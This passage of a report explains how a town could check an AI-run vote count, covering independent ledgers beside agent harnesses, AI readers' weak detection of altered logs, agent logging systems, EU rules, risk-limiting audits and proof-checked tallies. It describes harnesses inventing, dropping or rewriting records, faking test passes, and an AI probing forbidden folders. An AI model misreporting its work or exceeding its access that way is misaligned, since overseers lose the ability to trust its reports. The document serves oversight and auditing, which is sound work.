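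The models were much worse at judging what their answers were based on. Each had to quote its evidence and state whether anything beyond the agent's own words supported it. A program then checked who had written each quotation. The models overestimated the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's words by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points, even though the program leniently counted tool outputs filed by the harness itself as such support.

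The researchers then changed one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether the record had been altered.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini had the highest detection rate, at 85%, but it also flagged two in five clean records as altered. Claude flagged few clean records but missed half of the altered ones. If one record in ten had been altered, about half of the records Claude flagged would have been clean. The researchers deliberately made the changes hard to spot, so cruder tampering would probably be easier to catch. But Claude was no better at catching larger changes than smaller ones.

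Omissions were even harder to detect. Asked directly whether records from aider were faithful, Claude doubted 5 of the 13 faithful records and 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, a difference too small to mean much. DeepSeek doubted more of the faithful records (11 of 14) than of the incomplete ones (8 of 14). Claude flagged all 14 records that contained an invented sentence, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it repeated the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

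If a town asks an expert whether the AI's log looks right, the expert can object to an odd entry but may miss a skipped ballot, because it leaves no entry in the log.

### The second writer

A second writer is a recorder outside the executor's control that keeps its own account of the same events. Dai and colleagues placed recorders at the two points that no harness can avoid. A relay between the harness and the model copied every request and reply. Where the harness acts on the computer, a logger noted each program started and each file changed. The researchers combined these records into a hash-chained ledger and had a public service timestamp it. Another small program copied the harness's own record as the harness wrote it, so that later edits would show.

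Ordinary software then compared the two accounts. Items found only in the ledger were omissions, and items found only in the record were inventions or rewrites. The comparison needed a short set of rules for each record format, including exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before producing any records and then ran three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. The missing items it reported in 15 of them were commands that SWE-agent had actually dropped.

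These figures understate how much the exemptions matter. In an earlier test on 115 pairs of records in five formats, the comparison caught 109 alterations, but with only the exemptions named in advance, it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals. The researchers cut that to one by adding exemptions after reading the records. A town should therefore expect false alarms in its first trial count and should settle its comparison rules before the real count.

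The researchers also let an attacker who knew the rules try to get false entries past the comparison. This exposed one weakness, which they fixed.

The method assumes that the harness cannot write to the ledger, that it can reach the model only through the relay, and that whoever runs the ledger is honest. The researchers enforced the first two conditions in the GPT-5.5 runs with separate database permissions and a network whose only exit was the relay. To test the third, they asked the model's provider for its own copies of all 708 exchanges, and each matched the ledger exactly. Without an outside copy, a dishonest operator could rewrite the ledger unnoticed.

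A harness can also give the model false results. In 14 runs, the researchers set one up to change a failed software test into a pass before the result reached either the model or the record, so the copied messages also contained the false result. The logger on the computer still recorded the program's failure code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. The ledger can't be used to verify instructions that the harness writes itself, and it lacks the text of the last tool output in a run because the harness never sends that back to the model.

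Giving the ledger to the AI readers hardly changed how often they named the fault, and the researchers didn't ask them to look for alterations when they had it. The gain came from a program that compared the two accounts item by item.

### What agent logs guarantee and disclaim

Several systems from 2026 offer better records of what agents do, but they differ in who writes the record and what can go unrecorded.

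*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's action should sign the record of it. If an agent sends a payment, for example, the bank would issue a signed receipt. The agent never holds the signing keys, so neither it nor its operator can forge a receipt. Agent Flight Recorder records actions at a gateway between the agent and its tools, including what the agent proposed, which rules applied, who approved it, what ran and what changed. Zhang's PunkGo kernel runs on the user's own computer, and agents must submit their actions to it for logging.

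| Design | Who writes the record | What it offers | What it doesn't cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Flight Recorder | A recorder at the gateway | Later changes show up against roots lodged outside | Actions that bypass the gateway; the truth of entries written after a takeover |
| PunkGo kernel | The kernel, from what agents submit | Agents can't alter the log, and every accepted action gets an entry | Whether a submitted action really happened; a user with full control of the computer |
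| *Notarized Agents* | The service that receives the action | Neither the agent nor its operator can forge a receipt | Actions that reach no participating service |
| The *Hearsay* ledger | Loggers around the harness | Omissions and inventions show up | An operator who rewrites the ledger, unless someone else holds a copy |

Two of these systems treat completeness differently. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude it from their goals, because their recorder can't detect an action that never reached it. They suggest that special hardware could prove that the gateway was running unmodified software, but they haven't built this. Zhang lists completeness among PunkGo's guarantees, but means only that every action the kernel accepts gets an entry. The kernel doesn't carry out the actions, so an agent that reads 9,950 ballots and submits 10,000 readings would get 10,000 valid entries.

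PunkGo also leaves refused actions out of its permanent log. In one of Zhang's tests, the kernel recorded 15 permitted actions but none of the five forbidden ones. Zhang defends this trade-off by arguing that every attempt uses up part of an agent's limited budget, which discourages repeated probing, but notes that a user could choose to log refusals too. A town should log them, because the auditor would want to know if the AI tried to write to the clerks' folder of scans, even if the attempt failed.

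Existing recorders are fast enough. PunkGo handles about 400 actions a second, so it could log 10,000 ballots in 25 seconds, and Agent Flight Recorder adds about 48 microseconds per event. The difficult part is placing the recorder where the executor can't bypass it.

### Second writers for the town

Every ballot must pass through the clerks' numbering stamp, the scanner and the connection to the AI, so something other than the AI can keep a record at each point. The clerks' count sheet is already such a record for the stamp. The scanner can count sheets and record jams and restarts, provided the clerks control it and the contractor can't edit its log.

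The connection to the AI is easier to overlook. If ordinary software sends the scans one at a time, the AI can't choose which ballots to open, but that software is also a harness. If the contractor runs it, the contractor writes the only record of what the AI answered. The archive can keep its own record by running a relay that copies each scan sent to the AI and each reply. The contractor's software must have no other route to the model, which is hard to ensure if the model runs on the contractor's computers. In that case, the town could require the contractor to install the model on a machine that the county controls.

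These counts show where several kinds of error would appear.

| What happened | Numbers stamped | Sheets scanned | Replies copied | Lines in the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two ballots stuck together in the scanner | 10,000 | 9,999 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| The clerks scanned a batch of 50 twice | 10,000 | 10,050 | 10,050 | 10,050 |
| The contractor's software dropped 50 replies | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,950 |
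| The contractor's software changed 201 replies | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The AI misread 201 ballots | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the first row, the scanner, the relay and the log all show 9,999, and only the stamp shows that a ballot is missing. The scanner's count is weaker evidence than the stamp because the scanner reads a ballot only after something may already have gone wrong.

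The fourth row shows why totals aren't enough. Matching each copied reply to the log line with the same stamped number would expose all 201 changes. It would also catch software that dropped one ballot and invented another, which leaves the total at 10,000. In the last row, every reply would match the log because the relay copies the AI's misreadings too, so only someone looking at the paper could find them.

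An online consultation leaves no paper record, so independent record-keepers have to be in place from the first day. The organisation hosting the web form, if it is separate from the one running the AI, can number each response on arrival and send the respondent a signed receipt. A relay that passes the responses to the AI can then show which ones the AI received. If 64,600 people responded and the relay sent only 61,000 responses, nobody could honestly say the summary covered every response. The same numbering works for applications for grants or school places. However, the AI may receive a response and still give it no weight in the summary.

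### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Zhao points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it doesn't require cryptographic protection. A log written entirely by the executor could apparently satisfy it. According to Zhang, Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months, so a town that allows longer for legal challenges should set a longer period itself.

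These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national bodies to assess compliance. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* from the legal newsletter datalawgy.

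Counting votes will probably not fall under Article 12. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence an election or referendum, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a system used only for mechanical recognition and tallying of ballots should not count as high-risk. A language model that decides whether a faint mark expresses a choice may be doing more than "mechanical recognition". The draft doesn't address that case, and the Commission warns that its examples are not exhaustive and may change.

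The list covers some allocations, including AI systems that assign people to schools and other educational institutions, and systems that assess whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services. Allotment gardens and grants to companies don't appear to be covered, and the list has no entry for sorting consultation responses. A conventional school-matching program may also fall outside the Act, because the Act covers only what it defines as an AI system, and the draft places purely rule-based matching of voters to parties outside that definition.

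Dividing the roles doesn't change a system's classification. Under the draft, several AI components that together influence a decision count as one system, so a school authority can't avoid the logging duty by buying its executor and reporter separately. Adding a human reviewer also doesn't make a high-risk use low-risk under the draft.

Technical standards will fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was still a final draft in June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). A European standard written with Article 12 in mind, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May 2026. Its planned publication date is 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties begin (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). The topics that VDE, the German electrical engineering association, lists for this standard include which events to log, how to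 monitor a system in use and what to put in the instructions, but not an independent recorder. For now, a town that wants an independent recorder has to require one in the contract.

### When records reveal how people voted

Any extra record of a vote may help reveal who cast it. Georgia's scanners save an electronic record of the votes on each ballot and shuffle the records so that nobody can match them to voters. CBS News' *Voting equipment flaw could link Georgia voters to their ballots, experts say* reported that researchers had discovered in 2022 how to put the records back in the order in which people voted. Max Springer, a researcher at Princeton, later gave their report to a publicly available AI assistant, which undid the shuffle for ballots from Georgia's May primary. Springer was able to match most ballots in the counties examined to particular voters by adding other official records,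 including the scanners' audit log and the check-in records. The flaw doesn't allow anyone to change a vote.

A scanner log and a check-in list are independent records that help make a count checkable. Neither shows how anyone voted by itself, but if the records and the ballots share an order or timestamps, someone could match them and work out how people voted.

The town already breaks that link, because the clerks mix the ballots before stamping and scanning them. The register may show that a resident arrived at 9:14 and the scanner log that ballot 3,117 went through at 21:40, but nothing connects the resident to the ballot. Marilyn Marks of the Coalition for Good Governance, an election transparency group, proposed a similar stopgap for Georgia in which officials would collect the ballots in locked boxes, then shuffle and scan them at a central site.

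Georgia's election board instead rejected a proposal to order a software update before the November elections. The secretary of state's office restricted the release of some records and began working with a vendor to scramble the order of others before publication. Restricting access protects voters from outsiders, but not from officials who can still see the originals, and it leaves the public with less to check.

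Mixing a small group's ballots only with each other doesn't hide how its members voted if they all voted the same way. If a care home returns its own box of twelve ballots and all twelve favour the playground, anyone who sees those ballots knows how all twelve people voted. The clerks should count the ballots in each box, so that they can trace a missing ballot, and then mix the ballots from all the boxes together before stamping.

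An online vote needs more care because a hash chain preserves the order of the votes, which has to be removed. If the server chains votes as they arrive and also logs when each resident signs in, it recreates Georgia's problem. The server should encrypt the votes, shuffle the encrypted votes before anyone decrypts them, and keep no record linking a vote to its arrival time.

Even an inclusion proof can leak information. The proof for ballot 3,117 contains the hash of line 3,118, and with only two projects to choose from, anyone could work out what that line contains. As with a published commitment, each line therefore needs a long random string added before it is hashed.

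Consultation responses contain names and personal stories, so the checker needs a way to open some of them without seeing the rest. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each entry with its own key, so the operator can give the checker the keys to three entries out of a thousand. Separate keys could also help when a respondent asks the organiser to delete a response. Deleting the entry would make the log look tampered with, but Zhang suggests destroying the entry's key instead, which makes the text unreadable and leaves the Merkle tree intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether this satisfies European data protection law depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining data reveal.

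## Checking a count by sample and by proof

Misread ballots don't show up in the town's other records, so someone has to read the paper ballots to check for them. At half a minute per ballot, one person would need about 83 hours to read all 10,000. Reading a random sample can take under two hours, if the auditor knows how many ballots to read and when to stop. For later steps, such as applying a complicated voting rule, the town can instead ask the AI for a proof that a simple program can check.

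### How 156 ballots can confirm a winner

In a risk-limiting audit, people read randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won, or until they have read every ballot. If they read every ballot, their count replaces the announced result. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the announced outcome is wrong, whatever made it wrong. With a 5% limit, a wrong winner would survive the audit at most one time in twenty. The 5% applies only if the announced result was wrong, so it isn't the chance that the final result is wrong. The audit can't overturn a correct result, because only a full hand count can change the winner.

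The footbridge leads by 400 votes in the AI's count. If it didn't really win, the AI must have misread at least 200 ballots in its favour. A ballot drawn at random then has at least a 2% chance of being one of them. At 2%, the chance that 156 draws all miss is 0.98^156, or about 4%, so the auditor would find at least one misreading about 96% of the time.

This kind of check is called a ballot-level comparison audit, because the auditor compares each sampled ballot with the machine's reading of the same ballot. Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Indian Elections*, give the stopping rule that most Colorado counties were then using. In a two-way vote where every error moves a vote from one side to the other, the auditor can stop after *n* ballots if

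*n* ≥ (2γ / μ) × [*o* × ln(1 / (1 − 1/γ)) − *u* × ln(1 + 1/γ) − ln α]

Here μ is the reported lead divided by the number of ballots, which is 0.04 in the town, and α is the risk limit, 0.05. The auditor counts the errors in the sample: *o* is the number of ballots that the AI wrongly gave to the footbridge, and *u* the number it wrongly gave to the playground. The constant γ controls how the audit responds to errors. It must be at least 1, and the usual choice is 1.03905. (The full formula has two more terms for errors that change the lead by only one vote, such as a blank ballot read as a vote.)

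If the sample contains no errors, the formula gives 155.6, so the auditor needs 156 ballots. At a 10% limit, the full formula gives 120 ballots, as does Lindeman and Stark's simpler rule for that limit, 4.8 divided by μ.

The formula can be read as a running score that starts at 1. Each ballot the auditor reads multiplies the score by about 0.98. A ballot wrongly counted for the footbridge also multiplies it by about 27, and one wrongly counted for the playground roughly halves it. The audit stops when the score falls to 0.05.

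### What errors in the sample cost

A single ballot wrongly counted for the footbridge adds about 170 ballots to the required sample, raising it from 156 to 327. One wrongly counted for the playground removes only 35. This difference makes sense because only the first kind of error could have produced a false winner.

An AI that makes many errors can prolong an audit even if the errors cancel out. Suppose it misreads 2% of the ballots, 100 in each direction, so that the totals are exactly right. On average, each ballot the auditor reads would then add more than one ballot to the number still required. The auditor might still stop early by chance, but roughly one such audit in three would end in a full hand count of a correct result.

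The town can avoid most of this by choosing a larger γ. If γ is 1.5, a clean sample needs 225 ballots instead of 156, but auditing this error-prone AI would take about 400 ballots on average. The auditor must choose γ before drawing any ballots, since choosing it afterwards would break the guarantee, so the town should first measure the AI's error rate in a trial count. Mohanty and colleagues would also put the risk limit in law or regulation, so that auditors can't relax it for a particular contest.

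### Sampling without the AI's readings

If the town can't match each ballot to a line in the AI's log, the auditor can run a ballot-polling audit, which samples the paper ballots alone, much like an opinion poll. The auditor needs only the totals from the AI. The auditor starts a score at 1, then multiplies it by 1.04 for every footbridge ballot (twice the reported share of 0.52) and by 0.96 for every playground ballot (twice 0.48). The audit stops when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit.

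The two multipliers nearly cancel, so the score rises slowly. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) estimates the average number of draws as 2 ln(1/α) / μ², which is 3,745 for the town. Working directly from the two multipliers gives about 3,770, or 3,800 in round numbers.

These estimates are rough for a small town, because the approximation assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole. Each ballot is also put back after it is read, so 3,770 draws would involve only about 3,140 different ballots. The average is a poor basis for planning. According to Ottoboni and colleagues, a sample of average size is enough only slightly more than half the time, and a 90% chance of finishing takes two to four times as many draws. In the town that means at least 7,500 draws, so counting all 10,000 ballots by hand would be simpler.

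| Reported lead in 10,000 ballots | Sample when comparing each ballot with the AI's reading, if none differ | Average draws when sampling the paper alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 63 | 600 |
| 400 | 156 | 3,745 |
| 200 | 312 | 15,000 |

Halving the lead doubles the first kind of sample and quadruples the second. The total number of ballots hardly affects the sample size. Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, on a Senate race with a lead of nearly 1.2 million votes among about 10 million ballots, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). At a 5% risk limit, an audit that compared individual ballots and found no errors would need to check only about 52 ballots for the whole state, a third of the town's sample.

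States often can't compare single ballots with their electronic records because they have no quick way to find the paper ballot behind a particular record. Many instead count whole batches by hand and compare the batch totals. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026) describes an audit of this type. In *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) put the number of ballots auditors must read for a 1% lead in Connecticut at over 500,000 with batches, compared with around 1,200 when they can compare single ballots. The number that the clerks stamp on each of the town's ballots makes the small sample possible.

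### Drawing the ballots

The audit in the town would go as follows:

1. The auditor takes the AI's log from the county archive, adds it up and confirms that it gives the announced totals.
2. The auditor checks that the log has one line for each number on the clerks' count sheet.
3. Members of the public roll dice, and a published formula turns the result into 156 stamped numbers.
4. The auditor reads each of those ballots in front of observers, then looks up the AI's reading.
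5. The auditor applies the stopping rule and either stops or draws more ballots.

American states already draw their samples in much this way. In Georgia, state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice on 12 November 2026 to start that month's audits, as WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reported. A program uses the resulting 20-digit number as its starting point to select the ballots, and anyone can rerun it. Ottoboni and colleagues warn that the ballots, like the list of allotment applicants, must be in a fixed order before the dice are rolled. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) adds that observers must be able to see every audited ballot, or they have to trust the auditor's reading.

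Georgia also committed to its machine totals before auditing its June 2026 runoff. An official posted a hash of the file of batch totals on Twitter as the audit began. *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (Georgia Secretary of State, 2026) invites readers to hash the published file and compare the result with the posted hash.

### The list of ballots has to come from elsewhere

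Auditors draw their sample from a ballot manifest, an inventory of how many ballots exist and where they are. If the manifest comes from the system under test, the audit can confirm a false result. Suppose the playground won by 50 votes, but 450 playground ballots go missing between the clerks' stamp and the scanner. The AI correctly reads the other 10,000, among which the footbridge leads by 400. If the auditor draws 156 ballots from the AI's log, every one will match the AI's reading, and the audit will confirm the footbridge as the winner.

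The clerks' count sheet would show 10,450 ballots, so the gap would appear before anyone rolled the dice. If the auditor went ahead anyway, the sample chosen by the dice would almost certainly include at least one missing ballot. The standard practice is to assume the worst and count a ballot that nobody can find as a vote against the announced winner.

After the 2020 presidential election, Georgia counted all the ballots by hand and announced that this audit had confirmed Joe Biden's win by under 12,000 votes. Stark, the statistician who invented risk-limiting audits, disputes that it confirmed anything in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity* (2024). Officials had found thousands of uncounted ballots during the audit, and without a reliable inventory they couldn't tell whether more were missing. In Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, at least eleven tally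 sheets with over 3,900 votes were left out of the audit's totals. Stark also verified that the machine recount had included some of the county's ballots two or three times.

Stark found no evidence that the wrong candidate won, but argued that the audit couldn't provide evidence either way, because even a perfect count of an incomplete set of paper ballots doesn't show who won. State officials attributed the differences between the counts to human error in the hand count, but that wouldn't explain ballots that went through a scanner three times.

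A reliable manifest can be slow to produce, because someone usually has to count every ballot by hand. In the model used by Fuller and colleagues, this count takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states with moderate leads. They propose a faster method in which officials weigh or measure the stacks to get a rough trusted figure, compare it with the machine's numbers, and count a random selection of batches exactly. For California with a 3% lead, they estimate that this would make a ballot-level comparison audit about 438 times faster. The town wouldn't save much time, because its clerks already handle each ballot when they stamp it.

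### Re-reading the scanner's own pictures

Georgia runs a second kind of audit that looks more thorough because it covers every ballot in every contest. Most voters there choose candidates on a touchscreen, which prints a card with the choices in words and in a QR code. The scanner counts the QR code and saves a picture of the card. The company Enhanced Voting then uses text-recognition software to read the words in the pictures and compares them with the scanner's records. On ballots marked by hand, the software looks for filled ovals.

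*Ballot Image Audit Report* (Wilson, Musick and colleagues, 2026), the company's account of the May and June elections, reports discrepancies in 159 of almost 2.1 million ballots in May and 23 of 1.1 million in June. None changed a winner. In November, the same method found 204 discrepancies in 4.2 million ballots, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026).

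In Candler County, the audit found that officials had removed a disqualified candidate from one machine's settings but not another's. This shifted the votes on 12 ballots out of place, so that a "Yes" to a local sales tax could become a "No". For three ballots in Fulton County, a scanner had saved the right picture but attached the votes from an earlier ballot. Software could catch this because the correct picture didn't match the votes. If the scanner had saved the earlier ballot's picture instead, the picture and the votes would have matched, and all three ballots would have passed.

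Critics mainly object that the ballot images could be false. In *Ballot tabulation by uploading scanned images for OCR is quite insecure*, Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a hacked scanner can save any image in place of the real one. An intruder could also replace images on the county's computer or at the company. Marilyn Marks of the Coalition for Good Governance made a similar point about the 2024 image audit, telling the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that such audits help to locate discrepancies but "should not be considered the ground truth".

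The Georgia Secretary of State's *RLA, Ballot Image Audits of Special Election Confirm Election Outcome* describes the image audits and the paper audits together as "independent confirmation" of the count. The image audits are only partly independent. Enhanced Voting's software is separate from the scanner's and reads the words instead of the QR code, but everything it reads comes from the scanner. Wilson and colleagues largely concede this, writing that the method assumes counties supply genuine data, that current voting systems can't guarantee this, and that audits of the paper are essential. One of them, Matt Bernhard, had co-written a 2019 paper on altering ballot images automatically.

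The paper audits don't have this weakness. Election workers read the words printed on the cards in randomly chosen batches and compare their totals with the machine's (Homan, 2026, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month’s election*). In November the audits covered 20 contests and 600 batches with 1,050,204 ballots, at a 5% risk limit. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reported that the hand count agreed with the machines on 99.98% of the votes checked. This is far better evidence about the scanners than any number of matching images, but it applies only to the 20 audited contests, while the image audit covered all 1,155.

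Neither audit can show that the touchscreen printed what the voter chose. Only the voter can check that, and Appel estimates that about 7% of voters look carefully at the card. Stark therefore wants most voters to mark their ballots with a pen, as the town's residents do.

A town could run its own version of the image audit by having a second AI read the same scans. This could feasibly cover every ballot and would catch some misread marks, but it would not detect false scans. If someone replaced 201 scans of playground ballots with copies of footbridge ballots, both AIs would read the copies correctly and agree on the wrong winner. Comparing the 156 paper ballots with the log tests the scanner and the AI together, because a false scan and a misread mark both produce a log line that differs from the paper.

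### Poll tapes

Results can also go wrong after the machines have counted correctly. Appel's October 2026 series on poll tapes for Princeton CITP divides an American count into three stages: scanners count the ballots at each polling place, officials carry or send the results to a central office, and a computer there adds them up. When voting ends, each scanner prints its totals on a strip of paper called a poll tape, and poll workers sign it. Anyone who copies the tapes can add up the totals and compare the sum with the published result.

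The tapes cover the second and third stages, because hacking the central computer can't change a signed strip of paper. In Shelby County, Tennessee, in 2015, a photographed tape showed 546 votes for a precinct where the county had reported 330. An investigation found 1,001 missing votes. After Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, Nicolás Maduro claimed to have won with 51.2% of the vote. Opposition volunteers had collected tapes from 80% of polling places, which showed Edmundo González with 67%.

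Tapes are useful only if officials publish results in the same units as the tapes. An early-voting centre may serve 200 precincts, and a tape with separate results for each could be 600 feet long. In a later part of the series, Princeton CITP recommends one report for each scanner, on the tape and on the official website. Appel stresses that a tape can't reveal a fault inside the scanner, because the scanner prints whatever total it has computed. Finding such a fault takes a risk-limiting audit.

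In the town, the campaigns' copies of the AI's output file serve the same purpose as a poll tape and leave the same kinds of errors undetected.

### Answers that come with a proof

All these checks rely on paper, inventories or witnesses that the counting system doesn't control. A checker can also accept evidence from the executor itself, if nobody could produce such evidence for a false result.

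Computer scientists call a program a certifying algorithm if it gives a certificate with each answer that makes the answer easy to check. Suppose the town wants to split forty residents between two meeting rooms so that no two people who have quarrelled share a room. If a program says this is possible, the certificate is the list for each room, and anyone can look for quarrelling pairs. If the program says it is impossible, the certificate might be three residents who have all quarrelled with one another, since two of them must share a room. Whenever a split is impossible, there is always an odd number of residents who can be arranged in a ring so that each has quarrelled with the next. Finding the lists or the ring takes some searching, but checking them takes minutes and requires no knowledge of how the program works.

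Dirk Pattinson and Carsten Schürmann applied this idea to elections in *Vote Counting as Mathematical Proof* (2015). They wrote voting rules as a set of permitted steps, each with conditions. Their program outputs the winner and every step it took, starting from the ballots. The list of steps is a mathematical proof, which a separate program can check one step at a time.

For a choice between two projects, this adds little, since anyone can add up the log. It is more useful when voters rank several options. Suppose the town adds a bandstand to the ballot, and the rule is to eliminate the project with the fewest votes and transfer its ballots until one project has a majority. The proof might run like this:

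| Step | Footbridge | Playground | Bandstand | What the checker confirms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count first choices | 4,200 | 3,900 | 1,900 | Each ballot is in the pile of its first choice |
| Eliminate the bandstand | 4,200 | 3,900 | – | No project has over 5,000 votes, and the bandstand has the fewest |
| Transfer its ballots | 4,800 | 5,200 | – | Each of the 1,900 ballots went to its next choice |
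| Declare the playground the winner | 4,800 | 5,200 | – | The playground has over 5,000 votes |

To make the footbridge win, the AI might have tried to eliminate the playground first. The checker would reject that step, because 3,900 is more than 1,900. If the AI had transferred 1,300 of the bandstand's ballots to the footbridge when only 600 named it next, the checker would find the first misplaced ballot.

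The town can safely let the executor write this evidence, unlike its log, because a valid list of steps exists only if the result follows from the ballots. At worst, a dishonest or faulty AI can submit a proof that fails or submit none, so the town doesn't have to know whether the AI is honest, or even what kind of system it is.

The town still has to trust the checker, which can be short because it only tests whether each step meets its conditions. Each campaign could hire a programmer to write one from the published rule. In 2018, Milad Ghale and colleagues proved mathematically that their checker for a ranked voting system was correct, down to the instructions the processor carries out.

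### Proofs about votes that stay secret

The checker in that example reads every ballot. In an online vote, the organiser may not want anyone to see individual votes, even without names. End-to-end verifiable voting combines encryption with proofs so that people can check the whole count without trusting the software or learning how anyone voted. It relies on three checks.

The first check is whether the voter's device encrypted the right choice. In one common design, the device encrypts the vote and commits to the result by showing a short code. The voter can then either cast the vote or challenge the device to reveal what it encrypted. A challenged vote doesn't count, and the voter starts again. Because the device has to commit before the voter chooses, any attempt to change a vote risks detection. If one vote in twenty faces an unpredictable challenge, a device that encrypts the wrong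 choice 200 times has less than one chance in 20,000 of never being caught.

For the second check, the organiser publishes all the encrypted votes, and voters look up their codes to confirm that their votes are on the list. Not everyone has to do this, but an organiser who could guess which voters never check could drop their votes without being caught.

The last check covers the count. Some encryption methods allow anyone to combine 10,000 encrypted votes into one encrypted total without opening any of them. Officials then decrypt only the total and attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the published total matches the encrypted one without revealing anything else. Each voter's device must also prove that its encrypted vote contains exactly one vote, because otherwise a resident could cast 500 votes. In other systems, several servers shuffle the encrypted votes in turn, and each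 server proves that it passed on the same votes it received.

### A false proof that passed

Proofs of this kind are hard to design. In early 2019, Swiss Post opened the code of a new internet voting system to outside examination. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found a flaw that let a server replace votes while shuffling them and still produce a proof that the checker accepted.

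The flaw was in the commitments inside the proof. In its simplest form, a commitment of this type hides a value *v* as *g*^*v* × *h*^*r*, where *g* and *h* are public numbers and *r* is a secret random number. It works only if nobody knows the number *x* for which *h* = *g*^*x*. Someone who knows *x* can later claim to have committed to a different value *v′* by presenting *r* + (*v* − *v′*)/*x* in place of *r*, because the formula then gives the same commitment. Swiss Post's system let the server generate these public numbers without showing that it had chosen them at random, so a corrupt server could have known *x*.

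Separate checkers written from the same specification would all have accepted the false proof, because the specification did not require them to test where the numbers came from. The researchers also found an error in the proof of correct decryption, although exploiting it would have visibly turned votes into nonsense. Swiss Post responded that an attacker would have needed control of its secured servers, but the proofs were meant to protect the vote in that case.

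No canton had used the flawed shuffle in a real vote, and trials resumed in 2023 with a revised system. Outsiders found the faults because Swiss Post had published the code. A town that buys a system with "mathematical proof" of its results should require the contractor to publish the code and the specification, and allow time for people to attack them.

### What the proof starts from

A proof of the count starts from a list of votes. If the AI misread 201 playground ballots, the list already contains those errors, and every step from the list to the footbridge's victory can still be valid. A commitment prevents later changes to the list but doesn't correct it. The reading itself can't be proved correct, because no one can write a precise mathematical statement of what a faint pencil mark means. The town would therefore still need to check its sample of 156 ballots.

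The statement can also be wrong. If the checker is given a rule under which the footbridge wins all ties, a proof that the footbridge won after a tie will be valid even if the council adopted a different rule. Someone on the council has to read the formal rule, or have it explained line by line, and confirm that it matches the one the council adopted.

A contractor could also prove once that its tallying program follows the rule for every possible list of votes, instead of producing a new proof for each election. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work; verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

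AI is quickly reducing the work needed to produce machine-checkable proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. A month earlier, Claude had put the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026). Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speedup over manual work in a project that translated verified material from one proof language to another. People defined a correct translation once, and the computer checked each new translation against that definition.

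People can accept these proofs without trusting Claude, for the same reason the town can accept a list of counting steps from its AI. If Claude makes a mistake in a proof, the proof checker rejects the proof. But the proofs often prove less than the term "verified software" suggests. One of Anthropic's examples shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. A tallying program could have that property and still count every vote for the bandstand as a vote for the footbridge.

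A proof about a program also doesn't show that the contractor ran that program on the night, so a list of steps from the actual election is better evidence for the tally. Proofs about software are more useful for the parts of the system that must work correctly during the count, such as the relay that copies the AI's replies to the archive. If the relay loses a reply, checking the total afterwards won't recover it.

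## Checking an allocation when no participant sees the whole

An auditor can read 156 of the town's ballots in front of observers because the ballots have no names on them. Applications for school places include names and addresses, and sometimes details of a family's income or a child's health. Each family knows which schools it listed, its own priority scores and the place its child received. It usually doesn't know what other families listed, so it can't tell whether a rejection was correct. If the town published every application, anyone could rerun the allocation rule, but neighbours would also learn which families had claimed a low income.

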